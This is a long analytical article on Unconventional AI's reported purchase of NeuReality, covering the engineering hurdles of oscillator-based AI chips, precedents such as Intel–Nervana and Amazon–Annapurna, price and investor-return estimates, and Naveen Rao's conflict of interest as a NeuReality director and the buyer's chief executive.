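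Software turns a digital engineer's code into standard blocks and arranges them into a circuit. Small differences between transistors rarely affect such a circuit, but in an oscillator they change the answer. Suppose a model assumes that two oscillators have the same frequency and an attraction K equal to 5 percent of it, so they should settle in step. If manufacturing leaves one of them 1 percent faster, they settle 5.7° apart, because sin δ = Δ/2K = 0.01/0.10, where δ is the angle between them and Δ is the difference in frequency. A 5 percent difference puts them 30° apart, and with more than 10 percent they never settle.

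Temperature and supply voltage also change an oscillator's speed. If the whole chip warms evenly, its oscillators slow together, and the differences between their speeds stay about the same. A hot corner is worse because it slows only some of them. In its analog posting, Unconventional AI asks for "exhaustive analysis" of these effects, including Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the circuit many times with random variations in its components.

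Verification means checking a chip's design before manufacture. Engineers know the exact output a digital block should produce for each input, so NeuReality's team can check the chip's processor, memory and interfaces against those outputs. An image generator built from oscillators has no single correct output, so engineers have to check whether many runs produce the right range of results and decide how much error in the oscillators' phases to accept.

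Simulating enough runs is also slow. Sun and colleagues simulated oscillator circuits of 64 and 128 elements at the transistor level, while Un-0 has up to 16,384 elements. For larger circuits, engineers replace each component with a few equations that include its known faults. The results are only as accurate as those equations, so engineers need measurements from real chips to correct the equations. One of the main purposes of a test chip is to supply these measurements.

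After tape-out, the factory makes the masks used to print the circuit's pattern on silicon. NeuReality took the NR1 through this step at TSMC in a 7-nanometer process, which is more demanding than the 22- and 12-nanometer processes in Unconventional AI's posting. NeuReality's engineers know the checks a manufacturer requires and how to plan for a chip that comes back with faults. Fortune puts the cost of developing a modern AI chip with tens of billions of transistors at more than $500 million, which exceeds Unconventional AI's seed round. A test chip costs far less, but a product that needed several attempts could use up a startup's money.

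Even one ring oscillator can behave differently from its simulation. *Simple Ring Oscillator*, from Tiny Tapeout, a program that puts many small designs on a shared chip, describes a loop of seven inverters built to compare simulated and actual behavior. The circuit divides the oscillator's frequency by up to 256 so it can be observed from outside the chip. According to a slide from RPI, the engineering university in New York State, an early test wafer showed that design software had predicted circuit speed inaccurately. A digital designer can often compensate for such an error by running the clock a little slower, but in an oscillator computer, speed is part of the calculation.

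### Testing and calibrating the returned chips

When the first chips arrive, engineers power them up, start the processor and test one block after another. Intel's job posting *Silicon Validation Engineer*, for work on an AI processor, also lists finding faults in how the hardware, its built-in software and the rest of the system interact. NeuReality's team recently went through this with the NR1, which took about 21 months, from September 2023 to June 2025, to get from tape-out to the fully functional server described in the company's EU project report. If Unconventional AI's first product taped out at the end of 2027 and took as long, customers could try it in the autumn of 2029.

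Test equipment must also calibrate an oscillator chip by measuring how far each oscillator and coupling is from its intended value and storing a correction. The small version of Un-0 has about 8.4 million pairs of oscillators. At one millisecond per pair, measuring them all would take 2.3 hours per chip, far too long for a factory. Wang and Achour's sparse grid has about 38,000 pairs, which would take 38 seconds to measure. A dense design would therefore need circuits that measure many couplings at once, or a method of correcting the whole network from its outputs. The corrections may also have to change as the chip warms up and ages.

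NeuReality's digital experience helps less with calibration than experience from another analog company would. Mythic, which has been developing analog AI chips since 2012, advertised on DCVC's jobs site for an engineer experienced in calibration and test algorithms. NeuReality's chips compute digitally, so they don't need calibration to correct the numbers in a model.

NeuReality's experience is more useful for moving data. A processor has to load the couplings into an oscillator chip. At 4 bits each, 8.4 million couplings take up about 4.2 megabytes. One of the NR1's 100-gigabit ports could carry that in a third of a millisecond, which is over 30 times as long as the 10 microseconds Wang and Achour allow the oscillators to run. Reloading all the couplings for every picture would therefore be too slow.

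Reading the phases requires more precise timing. At 100 million cycles per second, dividing each cycle into 32 parts means distinguishing moments 0.3 nanoseconds apart, and the chip has to record every oscillator at the same instant. One reading of 4,096 oscillators is only 2.6 kilobytes, but a fast chip would produce readings very often. With runs of 10 microseconds, it would produce about 2 gigabits per second. If the oscillators settled in 0.18 microseconds, as they did in Sun and colleagues' simulated 128-oscillator circuit, the rate would be 114 gigabits per second, more than one NR1 port can carry. Putting the decoder on the same chip would avoid sending all that data elsewhere, but the decoder would have to process the readings as fast as they were produced.

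### Packaging, software and volume production

A bare chip needs a package that connects it to power and data and carries away heat. The package goes on a board, and the board goes in a server. NeuReality has built both a plug-in card and a complete server around the NR1, so it knows how to choose suppliers and test the assembled machine. Oscillators add stricter requirements. Heat from a nearby CPU or electrical noise from the board's power supply could shift their frequencies, so a chip that worked well alone might give worse results in a server.

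The software has to accept a model from a developer, load it onto the hardware and return results to users. NeuReality has written drivers and serving software for other companies' accelerators. An oscillator machine would also need a program that uses each chip's calibration data to convert the model's trained parameters into physical settings. Each chip might need its own file, and a replacement for a broken chip would need a new one, whereas an operator with 10,000 conventional accelerators can send the same file to all of them.

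In volume production, the work shifts from making a chip function to making every copy cheaply enough. Teal's *Product Engineer, Silicon Validation*, a job listing for the AI chip startup Etched, mentions testing chips on the wafer and after packaging, reducing test time, and qualifying several outside suppliers. Unconventional AI would also have to decide how much variation to accept in its oscillators. A strict limit would mean throwing away more chips, while with a loose one, picture quality might vary between customers' machines.

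NeuReality's own record is weakest at this last step, because it has announced no large order for the NR1. Unconventional AI is therefore acquiring a team that has finished a chip and built servers around it. Some of its members also worked on high-volume products for earlier employers.

### Two readings of the deal

Rao has consistently presented the purchase as a way to get people. He told Reuters that the company needed staff who could "build products and scale them", and he told Globes that the hardest thing in the industry was assembling a team that could build chips and the systems around them. According to EconoTimes's summary, the companies' announcement also emphasizes engineering capacity.

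The Hebrew edition of Globes gave a different purpose. According to the introduction to the article by גלעד, Unconventional AI is buying NeuReality to use its communication processors and operating system in developing energy-efficient AI chips. The introduction doesn't attribute this plan to either company, and the same journalist's English article for Globes that day doesn't mention it.

The explanation that Unconventional AI bought NeuReality for its team is better supported. Unconventional AI gives that explanation itself, and it fits the June job postings and the reported layoffs of sales staff. But the Hebrew report could still be right about what the engineers will do. People who have spent seven years on network chips and serving software would naturally reuse some of that work, and Rao calls the 1,000-fold goal "a systems problem as much as a physics problem".

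Some of NeuReality's technology would be easier to reuse than the rest. NeuReality designed the NR1 to work with any accelerator, according to AIwire, so it might serve as the host for an early oscillator chip if that chip had a standard connection. NEXUS's division of work between prefill and decode applies to today's language models and wouldn't help with a model like Un-0, but its ability to direct requests could. If each class of picture needs different couplings, the software could run all the requests for ships together, for example, so that the chip changed its couplings less often.

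### NeuReality's products and customers

Neither company appears to have said whether the NR1 and NEXUS will remain on sale, who will support existing users, or whether the NR2 chips will go into production. Outside sales will most likely shrink or stop while the engineers move to Unconventional AI's own chip.

Developing the NR2 network chip for other companies would occupy the same people Rao says he needs, and Unconventional AI, which has no product of its own, has little reason to maintain NeuReality's product line. It might still keep a small business going to learn from customers, or finish the NR2 for its own machines.

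Three organizations began NR1 pilots. Two of them, Cirrascale and Fidelity, could move their work to servers with conventional host processors, at some cost. The third, Rebellions, makes accelerators, so it would depend for host chips on a company that plans to replace accelerators. Rebellions would have good reason to look for another supplier even if Unconventional AI offered to keep supplying it.

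### Intel and Nervana

Rao was the seller in a similar deal in August 2016, when Intel bought his first company, Nervana. Nervana had about 50 employees and was designing an accelerator for training AI models, but had not finished a chip. Intel had decades of experience making processors and selling them to data centers, so Nervana seemed to be gaining the production skills that Unconventional AI now wants from NeuReality.

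The chip still came late. Intel said in October 2017 that it would ship the first Nervana processor by the end of the year. That version, Lake Crest, became a system for software developers, and Intel postponed the commercial chip to 2019. The redesign replaced Flexpoint, Nervana's unusual way of representing numbers, with a more widely used format. Nvidia had added circuits for AI arithmetic to its GPUs in 2017, so Nervana's design faced a much stronger competitor than when Intel bought the company.

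Intel launched the Nervana training chip in November 2019. In December it bought Habana Labs, which had chips for both training and inference, for about $2 billion. At the end of January 2020, less than three and a half years after buying Nervana, Intel stopped developing Rao's chip in favor of Habana's. Some of the NeuReality founding team that Rao is now hiring came from Habana.

### Amazon and Annapurna Labs

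In January 2015, Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip startup founded in 2011, for a reported $350 million. Amazon's cloud division was already using Annapurna's hardware in its servers. After the purchase, the team developed the Nitro cards, which take network and storage work away from a server's main processor. The NR1 does a similar job in AI servers.

The team then moved on to larger chips. Amazon introduced the Graviton server processor in November 2018, nearly four years after the purchase. In 2019 it made available Inferentia, a chip for running AI models, and in 2020 it announced Trainium, a chip for training them. Amazon has since produced several generations of these chips, and Annapurna is now the usual example of a small Israeli team that became much more valuable inside a large buyer.

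The biggest difference between Annapurna and Nervana was the customer. Amazon could put Annapurna's chips in its own data centers and adapt its own software to them. Cloud customers renting storage didn't need to know a Nitro card was involved. Intel had to persuade other companies to leave Nvidia's GPUs and the software they had written for them. Amazon also began with a limited, conventional component that saved money immediately, while Nervana's first product had to compete with Nvidia's best chips. When Nervana's design fell behind, Intel could buy a rival one, and doing so ended the project even though the chip worked.

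Like Amazon, Unconventional AI bought engineers with conventional skills. Its founders control the company, so no parent can cancel their project in favor of another. But its technology is further from standard practice than Nervana's was, and like Nervana it has to overtake GPUs that keep improving. It also lacks the data centers that gave Annapurna's team a guaranteed first customer. It could partly make up for that by running its own chips and selling the results. Users then wouldn't have to deal with the per-chip calibration or unfamiliar software. The company does not appear to have said whether it will sell chips, whole servers or a service.

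## What the price meant for investors, and Rao's position on both sides

Neither company has said what Unconventional AI is paying for NeuReality, so every public figure is an estimate, and most seem to come from one journalist. On the day of the announcement, Globes reported "market estimates" of $150 million to $200 million in cash and shares, and noted that the companies did not respond to questions about the terms. The same journalist's Hebrew article, published six minutes earlier, had "about $200 million" in its headline. The next morning, NEWSru.co.il gave the figure as $200 million, without "about". פיאלקוב used "more than $150 million" in a headline, and EconoTimes credited Globes with the estimate.

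No article names a second source, so repetition across outlets doesn't make the $200 million figure more reliable. The $50 million difference between the low and high estimates matters a good deal to the sellers.

The price works out to between $3.75 million and $5 million for each of the about 40 people due to move. That is a lot to pay for hiring, even in this industry, though Unconventional AI also gets NeuReality's chip designs and software.

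### How much NeuReality had raised

Globes puts NeuReality's total funding at $105 million. The rounds that are publicly known do not easily add up to that.

| Date | Event | Amount | Reported total or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First outside investors | Not public | Valuation of $12 million |
| February 2021 | Seed round announced | $8 million | |
| December 2022 | Series A | $35 million | Total of $48 million |
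| July 2023 | Round listed by PitchBook | $37 million | Valuation of $220 million |
| March 2024 | Round with an EU fund | $20 million | Total of $70 million |

The early backers included Rao himself, the Israeli funds Cardumen Capital and OurCrowd, and Varana Capital, a Colorado private equity fund that Globes describes as NeuReality's first investor and largest shareholder. Startups Magazine's *Israeli startup emerges from stealth with $8m seed* covered the 2021 announcement. Investors in the Series A, the first large round after the seed stage, included Samsung Ventures and the memory maker SK Hynix, according to Globes' *AI inferencing platform NeuReality raises $35m* (2022). That article puts the total raised by then at $8 million, which must be a mistake because the round alone was $35 million. Analytics India Magazine gives a more believable total of $48 million.

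Globes took the $37 million round of July 2023 from PitchBook, a database of private investments, but a separate round of that size does not fit NeuReality's own figures. When the company announced its next $20 million in *Europe Leaps Ahead in Global AI Arms Race* (2024), it gave its total funding as $70 million, so it had raised $50 million before that. A separate $37 million round would have made the earlier total $85 million. The figures fit if PitchBook was listing the Series A with another $2 million added at a late closing. Three of the investors that led the Series A (Cardumen, Varana and the Israeli firm XT) are also listed as leaders of the July 2023 round. The $220 million valuation therefore probably belongs to the Series A, and investors may have agreed to it as early as 2022.

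The $105 million that Globes reported at the sale is $35 million more than the company's total in March 2024, and NeuReality does not appear to have announced any round in between. The figure may include a double count, because $48 million, $37 million and $20 million add up to exactly $105 million. In that case, NeuReality raised about $70 million.

The other explanation is that existing investors quietly put in more money, which the company's costs make quite likely. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that supports technology companies, lists NeuReality at the "initial revenues" stage and gives its headcount as 80 in one place and 65 in another. At an assumed $200,000 per employee per year, the $20 million round would have lasted 15 to 18 months, excluding chip manufacturing. NeuReality operated for 31 months after that round and designed a second generation of chips.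 It may have had cash left from the Series A, but it probably needed more.

### A gain for the first investors, a loss for later ones

A price of $150 million to $200 million is 9 to 32 percent below the $220 million valuation. Globes concludes that the deal gives investors a reasonable return but "falls far short of what they had aimed to achieve". Each investor's return depends on when they invested.

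An investor who put in $1 million at the 2020 valuation of $12 million would have received 8.3 percent of the company. Each later round reduced that percentage by creating new shares. If those rounds cut it in half, the stake would be worth between $6 million and $8 million at the sale price. An investor who put in $10 million at the $220 million valuation got 4.5 percent, worth $6.8 million to $9.1 million at the same price, or less if the company issued more shares afterward.

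Fialkov calls the deal a positive return because the price is higher than the $105 million raised. That comparison overstates the investors' return because founders and employees also own part of the company. If investors held 70 percent of the shares and everyone received the same amount per share, a $150 million price would give them $105 million. They would only get their money back, after as long as six years.

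### Who gets paid first

Shareholders in a startup often receive different amounts per share when it is sold. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. NeuReality's terms are not public, so the following example is only an illustration.

If investors were entitled to get their $105 million back first, $45 million would remain from a $150 million price and $95 million from a $200 million price. Investors would also share in the remainder if their preferred shares were "participating." The table assumes that investors own 70 percent of NeuReality, and founders and employees 30 percent.

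| Price | Method | Investors receive | Founders and employees receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Same amount per share | $105 million | $45 million |
| $150 million | Investors repaid first, then share the rest | $136.5 million | $13.5 million |
| $200 million | Same amount per share | $140 million | $60 million |
| $200 million | Investors repaid first, then share the rest | $171.5 million | $28.5 million |

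If investors hold participating shares, the founders and employees would receive less than half as much at a price of $150 million as at $200 million. So the people who are supposed to build Unconventional AI's product may care most about which price is correct.

With the more common "non-participating" shares, each investor chooses between a refund and a share of the price. The investor who paid $10 million for 4.5 percent would take the refund, because the shares would bring in at most $9.1 million. The 2020 investor would give up the $1 million refund and take the $6 million or more. Later investors would then lose nothing, and the founders, employees and earliest backers would bear the cost of the disappointing price.

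If the $105 million is a double count and investors put in only $70 million, then $80 million to $130 million would remain after they got their money back. A buyer that mainly wants a team also often reserves part of the price for employees who stay for several years, which leaves less for everyone else.

### What the stock is worth

Unconventional AI is paying partly in its own shares. If the price were a hypothetical $200 million, half of it in stock, NeuReality's shareholders would receive $100 million of new shares, or about 2.2 percent of Unconventional AI at its December 2025 valuation of $4.5 billion.

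Paying half in stock makes sense for Unconventional AI because the $100 million in cash would already use up 21 percent of its $475 million seed round, and it still has chips to manufacture. For the sellers, the stock makes half the price depend on the success of the oscillator computer or whatever else the company ends up building. If Unconventional AI's value fell by half, the $200 million deal would have been worth $150 million. If the company failed, the sellers would be left with the $100 million in cash, slightly less than investors had reportedly put into NeuReality. If it became worth $45 billion, the stock alone would bring them close to $1 billion, or somewhat less after further share sales.

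Unconventional AI has no product on sale, so its $4.5 billion valuation isn't based on sales or profits. Investors paid for the founders' record and the chance that a very efficient chip will work. Bornstein and colleagues, whose firm co-led the round, called it "an incredibly ambitious bet". Venture firms can afford such bets because they make dozens of them, and one big success pays for many failures. An engineer at NeuReality who receives shares has only this one bet, and their salary depends on the same company.

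The type of share also matters. A startup's valuation is its total number of shares times the price the newest investors paid, and those investors normally get preferred shares. If NeuReality's shareholders received ordinary shares, those shares would be worth less than the headline valuation implies. If Unconventional AI did badly and was sold to another company for $600 million, a 2.2 percent stake ought to bring in $13 million. But if the seed investors could claim their $475 million first, only $125 million would remain for everyone else, and the stake would bring in about $3 million.

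Unconventional AI does not appear to have announced a new valuation since December 2025, and Nellis still used the $4.5 billion figure when reporting the purchase. The two boards must have agreed on a value for the shares, and it may have been above that figure, because Unconventional AI had released a model and developed a test chip since then. At a valuation of $9 billion, $100 million of stock would be only 1.1 percent of the company.

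A new round could also set a market price for the stock fairly soon, since Rao plans to raise up to $1 billion in all. If the company sold the remaining $525 million of shares at an unchanged valuation, the sellers' 2.2 percent stake would shrink to just under 2 percent, but its dollar value would stay the same. The stock would still be hard to sell, because private companies usually restrict sales of their shares. Venture funds typically have to return money to their investors after about ten years, so a fund that backed NeuReality in 2020 may need to sell around 2030. Unconventional AI originally planned to have its first product ready at about that time.

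### Rao as investor, director and buyer

Rao invested in NeuReality in 2020 and joined its board by February 2021. NeuReality still described him as a director in March 2024. Nellis writes that Rao "served on" the board, but does not say when he left or whether he was still a member when it voted on the sale. The size of his stake is not public.

Rao therefore had reasons to want both a high and a low price. A director of NeuReality has a duty to get its shareholders a good deal, while the chief executive of Unconventional AI has a duty not to overpay. Rao also had his own money in both companies, including $10 million in Unconventional AI's seed round.

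Rao's financial interest probably lay mostly with the buyer. If he owned 1 percent of NeuReality and 20 percent of Unconventional AI, for example, raising the price by $10 million would earn him $100,000 as a seller and cost him $2 million as an owner of the buyer. Both percentages are invented, but early individual investors usually end up with a small stake, and a founding chief executive often has one of around 20 percent. With those stakes, the conflict of interest would have been a greater risk to NeuReality's other shareholders than to Unconventional AI's.

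Unconventional AI's investors could have a different worry, that Rao chose NeuReality because he knew and had backed it, when another team might have suited the job better. An investor may also want to see a struggling company he supported end respectably. The price is only 3 to 4 percent of Unconventional AI's valuation, so a modest overpayment would not hurt its investors much, but a poor choice of team could set them back years.

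Companies have standard ways of handling such conflicts. The director discloses his interest, recuses himself from the board's discussions and vote, and does not see the papers it prepares for the negotiation. Directors with no stake in the other side negotiate in his place. The board can also hire an outside firm to judge whether the price is fair, invite other bids, or seek approval from shareholders who have no interest in the buyer. Rao runs the buyer and has explained the purchase to the press, so he could hardly withdraw from that side, and recusal would have been most useful at NeuReality.

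It is unknown how much of this happened. Both boards approved the deal, but EconoTimes's account of the announcement mentions neither a recusal nor an outside valuation. Private companies rarely publish such details, so their absence is weak evidence that anything went wrong. In the summer of 2023, NeuReality's board included Lynn Comp, a vice president at AMD, and CJ Bruno, a former Intel executive, alongside Rao, according to a company announcement on PR Newswire. Comp and Bruno could have handled the sale if they were still directors in 2026, but it is unclear whether they were.

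Varana may have been better protection against a low price than any procedure, because as the largest shareholder it had the most to lose. Cardumen, OurCrowd, XT and Samsung also stood to lose, and no report names any of the five as an earlier investor in Unconventional AI. But they may not have had much choice if NeuReality was running out of money and had no other offer.

Rao's familiarity with NeuReality also had advantages. A buyer normally gets a few weeks to inspect a chip startup, while everyone there is trying to make a good impression. Rao had years of board reports, and would have known why the NR1 took so long to validate, which customers were serious and which engineers solved the hardest problems. For a purchase that is mainly about people, that knowledge is more useful than an inspection of the accounts, and it lowers the risk of an expensive mistake.

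But Rao got that knowledge as a director, whose job was to use it for NeuReality. Someone who knows how many months of cash a company has left also has a good idea of the lowest price it would accept. His presence could also have put off other buyers, because a rival that outbid a former board member would have to wonder what he knew that made him stop. A board in NeuReality's position therefore has good reason to look for other offers before talking to an insider, but neither company has said whether NeuReality did.

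### Did being Israeli hold NeuReality back?

According to the introduction to גלעד's Hebrew Globes article, the deal illustrates how hard it is for Israeli chip companies to grow independently. Other prices in the industry support only part of this claim.

Intel's purchase of Habana Labs in December 2019 is the obvious comparison, because Habana and NeuReality share a country, an industry and some of their people. Habana had raised roughly $120 million, not much more than NeuReality's reported total, but Intel paid $2 billion for it, 10 to 13 times NeuReality's estimated price. Habana also gave up its independence, but a sale at that price was not a sign of difficulty. Intel badly needed Habana's chips because its own AI chips were running late.

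Xsight Labs (2026) is a more direct counterexample. It has offices in San Jose and Tel Aviv and makes network chips for AI data centers, including a data processing unit that runs at 800 gigabits per second, four times the combined speed of the NR1's ports. In July 2026 it raised more than $300 million by selling new shares at a valuation of $2.8 billion. Investors in such sales often get protections that make the valuation higher than what a buyer would pay for the whole company. Even after a large discount for this, Xsight would be worth several times as much as NeuReality, and it remains independent.

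Investors did not avoid young Israeli chip companies in 2026 either. Twelve days before the NeuReality announcement, Globes' *New Herzliya-based co aims to shake up AI chip market* (2026) reported that Axonica Labs, founded by a former Qualcomm executive, was raising up to $80 million before it had held a seed round. Eighty million dollars is about three-quarters of what NeuReality reportedly raised in seven years.

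American competitors raised much more than NeuReality. Upscale AI, a networking startup in California, raised $500 million and reached a $2 billion valuation in under 18 months, according to Fortune (2026), with Nvidia among its investors. Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Raises $230 Million From Arm Holdings, Qatar* (2026) reports that Positron, an accelerator company in Nevada, raised more than twice NeuReality's lifetime total in one round. Arm, which took part in that round, had also made a smaller investment in NeuReality. Buyers have also paid more for American teams. In September 2025, Nvidia reportedly paid more than $900 million to hire the chief executive and other staff of Enfabrica, a California maker of AI network chips, and to license its technology.

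Funding and customers explain NeuReality's price better than nationality does. Xsight announced its round after several network operators had chosen its chips, whereas NeuReality had pilots but no large order. NeuReality was also trying to develop a network chip, a host processor and an operating system on a budget that would not have paid for one leading AI chip. It was also unlucky to raise its biggest round just before investors became willing to pay far more for AI hardware. It announced that round, its Series A, on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out.

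The sale is more awkward for the fund of the European Innovation Council, an EU body that supports new technology. The fund joined the March 2024 round after the EU gave NeuReality a €2.5 million grant. According to Globes' *Israeli chip co NeuReality raises $20m, including from EU's EIC* (2024), part of the purpose was to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese chip companies. If the sale closes and the fund takes part of its payment in stock, it will own a small stake in an American chip company.
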